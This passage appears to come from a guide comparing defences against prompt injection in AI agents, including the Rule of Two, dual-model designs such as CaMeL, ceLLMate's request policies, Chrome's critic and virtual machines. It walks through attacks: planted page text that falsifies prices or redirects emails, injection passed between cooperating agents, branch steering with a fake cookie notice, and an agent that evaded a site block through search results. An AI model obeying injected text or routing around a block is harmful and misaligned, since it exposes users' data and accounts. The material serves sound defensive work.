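| Empty profile on the same laptop, with file access | Contracts and other files | Yes | Yes |
| VM with the contracts folder mounted | Contracts | Yes | Yes |
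| VM with a blank table and no logins | Only the task itself | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent that reads saved quotations, without web access | Quotations | Yes, from the suppliers | Only its connection to the language model |

A VM doesn't remove any of the conditions by itself. The agent inside still reads hostile pages, and it sends a request to somebody's server every time it opens one. The fourth set-up lacks private data only because the office manager left it out. An empty profile removes the data behind her logins but not the files on her laptop.

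The trifecta describes only data theft, while Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers harmful actions. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. In one of Meta's examples, a web research assistant runs its browser in a restrictive sandbox without saved logins, much like the office manager's VM with a blank table.

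Meta also allows an agent to exchange one property for another during a session. The supplier agent could fill in the table from public websites, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the emailed quotations. Text from the third supplier's page might still lead it to enter a false price, but it could no longer send the quotations to anyone.

Willison objects in *New prompt injection papers* that Meta's diagram marks as safe an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things, though such an agent may do damage even without private data. In the empty VM, a hijacked agent could still send hundreds of bogus quotation requests in the manufacturer's name. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or false information in the agent's answer.

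### Separating planning from reading

Neither rule offers much to an owner whose agent has to read private mail and answer it unsupervised. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing such an agent between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes work between them. In the supplier comparison, it would work like this:

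1. The privileged model reads the office manager's request and tells the controller to fetch the third supplier's page.
2. The controller stores the page under a label, such as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the label.
3. The privileged model asks for the price in $VAR1, and the controller sends the page to the quarantined model with that question.
4. The controller stores the answer as $VAR2, again without showing it to the privileged model.
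5. The privileged model tells the controller to put $VAR2 in the table.

The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model, which can't open the contracts folder. The line can still make that model return a false price. Willison allows one exception to the separation, in which the controller may show the privileged model an answer after checking that it belongs to a fixed list, such as "in stock" or "out of stock".

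Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets page text reach the privileged model would also undo the protection.

Another flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025, is that the design protects the choice of actions but not the data that goes into them. Suppose the office manager asks the agent to email her box specification to the sales address on each supplier's site, and a stranger has planted a different address in a customer review. The quarantined model returns the stranger's address, and the controller follows the plan and sends the specification there. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a related example in which the quarantined model quotes private notes in a reply that is then sent according to the plan.

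#### How CaMeL tracks data

DeepMind's system, CaMeL, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. For the specification, the program might look like this:

```
page = open_page(supplier_3)
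address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the sales email address", page)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=specification)
```

Purpose-built software called an interpreter runs the program line by line and attaches tags, known as capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) says these tags record the value's sources and who may read it. The address inherits the tag of the page it came from, so the interpreter can identify it as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the call and its tags and determines whether to allow it. A policy for email might allow known recipients and prompt the user about any other.

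In this example, CaMeL would ask the office manager before sending the specification to the stranger's address. She would still have to notice that the address was wrong. DeepMind's researchers concede that users must write and maintain CaMeL's policies and may tire of approving exceptions. Willison, who has spent two decades in application security, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

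FIDES, a similar system, plans one action at a time and hides the results of earlier tool calls from the planner. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES can let yes-or-no answers and choices from short lists past a policy, because they give an attacker only limited influence. A long series of such answers could still give an attacker greater influence. FIDES's own tests did not enable this option.

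### What the separation costs

According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), all these designs share the principle that the agent makes no decisions based on untrusted data. This rules out some useful work. If the office manager says "follow the ordering instructions on the supplier's site", the planner can't write the program, because the steps are in the text it isn't allowed to read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose 2025 paper Willison quotes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, openly accept this limitation. Their patterns "explicitly prevent" agents from solving arbitrary tasks, in exchange for resistance to injection.

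These rules reduce an agent's usefulness least when it works through a few well-defined tools. DeepMind's researchers claim that CaMeL effectively solves AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use functions such as "send email" and "get calendar". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's loss of usefulness on that benchmark as comparatively modest.

They also found a weakness in systems made of several agents. In their demonstration, which used three agents all running CaMeL, a coordinating agent had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. It got the records from a database agent and wrote the summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. A line planted in the database thus became part of what the messaging agent treated as its user's request, and the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

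Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't read. On their own benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channel. They switched off all data policies, so these figures measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. The separate channel helps mainly against an attacker who targets the handover between agents. The office manager's two agents have such a handover, so the research agent's table should reach the second agent as data, never as part of its instructions.

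Agents that operate a screen lose much more performance. A planner that can't see the screen has to anticipate everything that might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a complete program with a branch for each likely situation, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. A quarantined model then identifies which situation applies from the screen. The average program had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the separation.

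Even then, an attacker can influence which branch the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The quarantined model reported the notice's position, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies help little against this because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could cover. The researchers tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying structure and asking a second model, but they devised attacks against each check.

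### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies only when the program reaches each tool call, so an agent may do most of a job before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must have approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval, CaMeL detects this only at the last step. Their extension, CaMeLoT, works out every path the program could take and checks each one against the rules before any tool runs. It can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as "close or escalate every ticket you open". An unsafe plan never starts, so the owner has nothing to undo. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

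*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to code that an agent writes as it works. The system accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole, so a rejected piece changes nothing. In testing, the agent solved 76% of 392 customer-service-style tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent. Both systems depend on someone correctly listing the permitted tools and data, and neither can reverse an action that the rules allowed.

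### Rules on web requests

A browser agent mostly clicks and types, and the same click can open a message on one page and delete it on another. A rule that permits clicks only in some parts of the screen therefore makes no sense. Blocking particular commands doesn't work well either. In *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent that was blocked from opening a site directly found it through a search engine and clicked the result.

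Their system, ceLLMate, instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites. Whatever the agent clicks, a change to the user's account normally reaches the website as a request with a definite meaning. For example, adding a login key on GitLab, a site for software projects, always sends the same kind of request to the same address.

Meng and colleagues want each website to first publish an "agent sitemap" that matches requests to named actions such as "view cart" or "place order". The website or another trusted party also writes policies that allow an action, forbid it or set a condition, such as a maximum price. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model chooses the sites and the smallest set of policies the task needs. The model receives only the user's request and the list of policies, so a hostile page can't influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and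 a Chrome extension enforces it until they change it.

Conditions can be hard to enforce. A $50 limit on each order wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from placing two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count requests. On Amazon, the total appears on the page but not in the order request, so the extension has to read it from the page and update it when the agent changes quantities.

#### Tests and limits

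To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had complete control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that attacked GitLab directly, such as by deleting a project or stealing access tokens, while the active policies allowed only reading and writing comments on reported issues. The extension blocked all 12, which shows that the enforcement works, but each attack needed an action that the policies forbade. ceLLMate doesn't examine what the agent writes in a permitted comment, so an attacker could still use one to post a malicious link.

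A model chooses the policies, so that step is less certain. The three models tested chose the right set in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of website. For shopping tasks that also required a value such as a price limit, they got both the policies and the value right in 81% to 97% of cases. One model confused a wish list with a shopping cart. If the user notices such errors when she confirms the policies, she can correct them.

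The extension adds little delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without it, 14.9 seconds with 100 actions in the sitemap (about 7% longer) and 16.0 seconds with 300 (about 15% longer). An agent usually spends more time waiting for its model.

The supplier comparison is a more serious difficulty for ceLLMate, which grants no access unless the user names the websites. The office manager would have to list all four suppliers. Each supplier, or someone else she trusts, would also have to write a sitemap and update it when the site changes. ceLLMate adds no protection against actions that a sitemap omits.

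She would still gain something from ceLLMate, which blocks sites that the task doesn't need. The hidden line couldn't have directed the agent to the company mailbox, even in her everyday profile. The rule would not have protected the contracts on her disk, because opening a local file sends no web request. Foerster and colleagues note that, for the same reason, this approach is hard to extend to desktop programs. ceLLMate also doesn't yet interpret WebSockets, the continuous connections that some sites use for live updates.

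### Chrome's critic and site limits

Google has put part of the dual-model idea into Chrome's Gemini agent. In December 2025 Parker described the agent's "User Alignment Critic", which he says was partly inspired by CaMeL and the dual-model pattern. Unlike CaMeL, Chrome lets the planning model read web pages. After the planner chooses an action, the critic, a separate Gemini model, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects it, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures the planner can hand control back to the user.

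The critic sees information about the proposed action but no unfiltered page content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. This separation is stricter than in Gemini's Action Safety Agent, which also considers the steps taken so far. However, it gives the critic less context. If the planner proposes emailing "the requested document" to a supplier, the critic may be unable to tell that only the supplier requested it.

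Chrome's limits on where the agent may read and where it may type also work without a sitemap. They are designed to let the agent pass data only to sites where it may type, and to hide embedded content that comes from unrelated sites, such as advertisements, from the agent. This would remove the fake cookie notice in Foerster's attack if the advertisement came from another site.

Meng and colleagues criticise these limits as coarse because they distinguish only between reading a site and acting on it. If the office manager's agent may type on a supplier's portal to request a quotation, it may also place an order there. Chrome relies on other checks for that case. The agent asks for confirmation before visiting listed sensitive sites, such as banks, and before signing in with a saved password. Parker writes that the agent "will try" to pause for the user before a purchase, payment or message,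 which suggests that a model helps to recognise these moments and could miss one.

### What rules stop and what a VM contains

Action rules and VMs fail in different situations:

| Event | Action rules | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| The agent places an order in a logged-in account | Blocked, if a rule forbids orders | Not blocked |
| The agent sends harmful text in a permitted message | Usually not blocked | Not blocked |
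| The agent opens last year's contracts | Blocked, if the rules cover file tools | Blocked, if the folder is not in the VM |
| An attacker's program runs on the agent's machine | Largely outside their control | Contained, unless the program escapes |
| The owner needs a clean system afterwards | No help | Rebuild from the base image |

For an agent that works inside valuable accounts, rules that limit its actions give more protection than a VM does. The supplier's server will accept an order whether it comes from a VM or a laptop. But the rules need a safe place to run. ceLLMate assumes that the agent can't read local files, change browser settings or use developer tools, and that no hostile extension interferes with its requests. The fake price calculator could violate all of these assumptions if it were running on the office manager's laptop.

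Rashidi describes another system with the same dependence, the Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a policy. With a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%, assuming they couldn't compromise the checking software. This assumption is more reasonable if the agent runs in a VM and the checker runs outside it.

Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation and access control on a shared benchmark, so there is little good evidence of how the two approaches compare. The evidence for action rules also comes from a fairly small group of researchers, since Ilia Shumailov of the AI Sequrity Company co-wrote the papers on ceLLMate, CaMeL for desktops and CaMeL for several agents. The comparison therefore rests mostly on how the mechanisms work. On that basis, a VM is the better first step for an agent that can run code or install software, and action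 rules matter more for an agent that mainly uses online accounts.

### Who can deploy each defence

A user can set up a VM or an empty profile today and follow the Rule of Two by choosing which tools to connect. She can't add CaMeL to somebody else's agent. Willison points out that such designs don't help people who combine tools from different makers, because no single developer controls the combination. According to Sophos, some products, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, have a sandbox that the user must switch on. The ceLLMate extension is open source, but a user would get little from it on sites without a sitemap.

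An organisation that builds its own agents can separate planning from reading and write its own policies. It could also write sitemaps for its internal websites, whose requests its developers already know. Meng and colleagues wrote sitemaps by hand for 51 GitLab operations. Administrators can use Chrome's company settings to control extensions and restrict what the agent's browser may do. All of this needs maintenance, and a small manufacturer may have nobody to do it.

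Only the vendor can change how a commercial agent plans or add a critic to it. Customers mostly have to trust that such features work, although Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of Chrome's agent defences.

The office manager can still get one kind of action rule without writing any software. If she gives the agent a dedicated buyer's account that can't place orders, the supplier's server enforces that limit even if an attacker takes over the agent, the browser and the VM.
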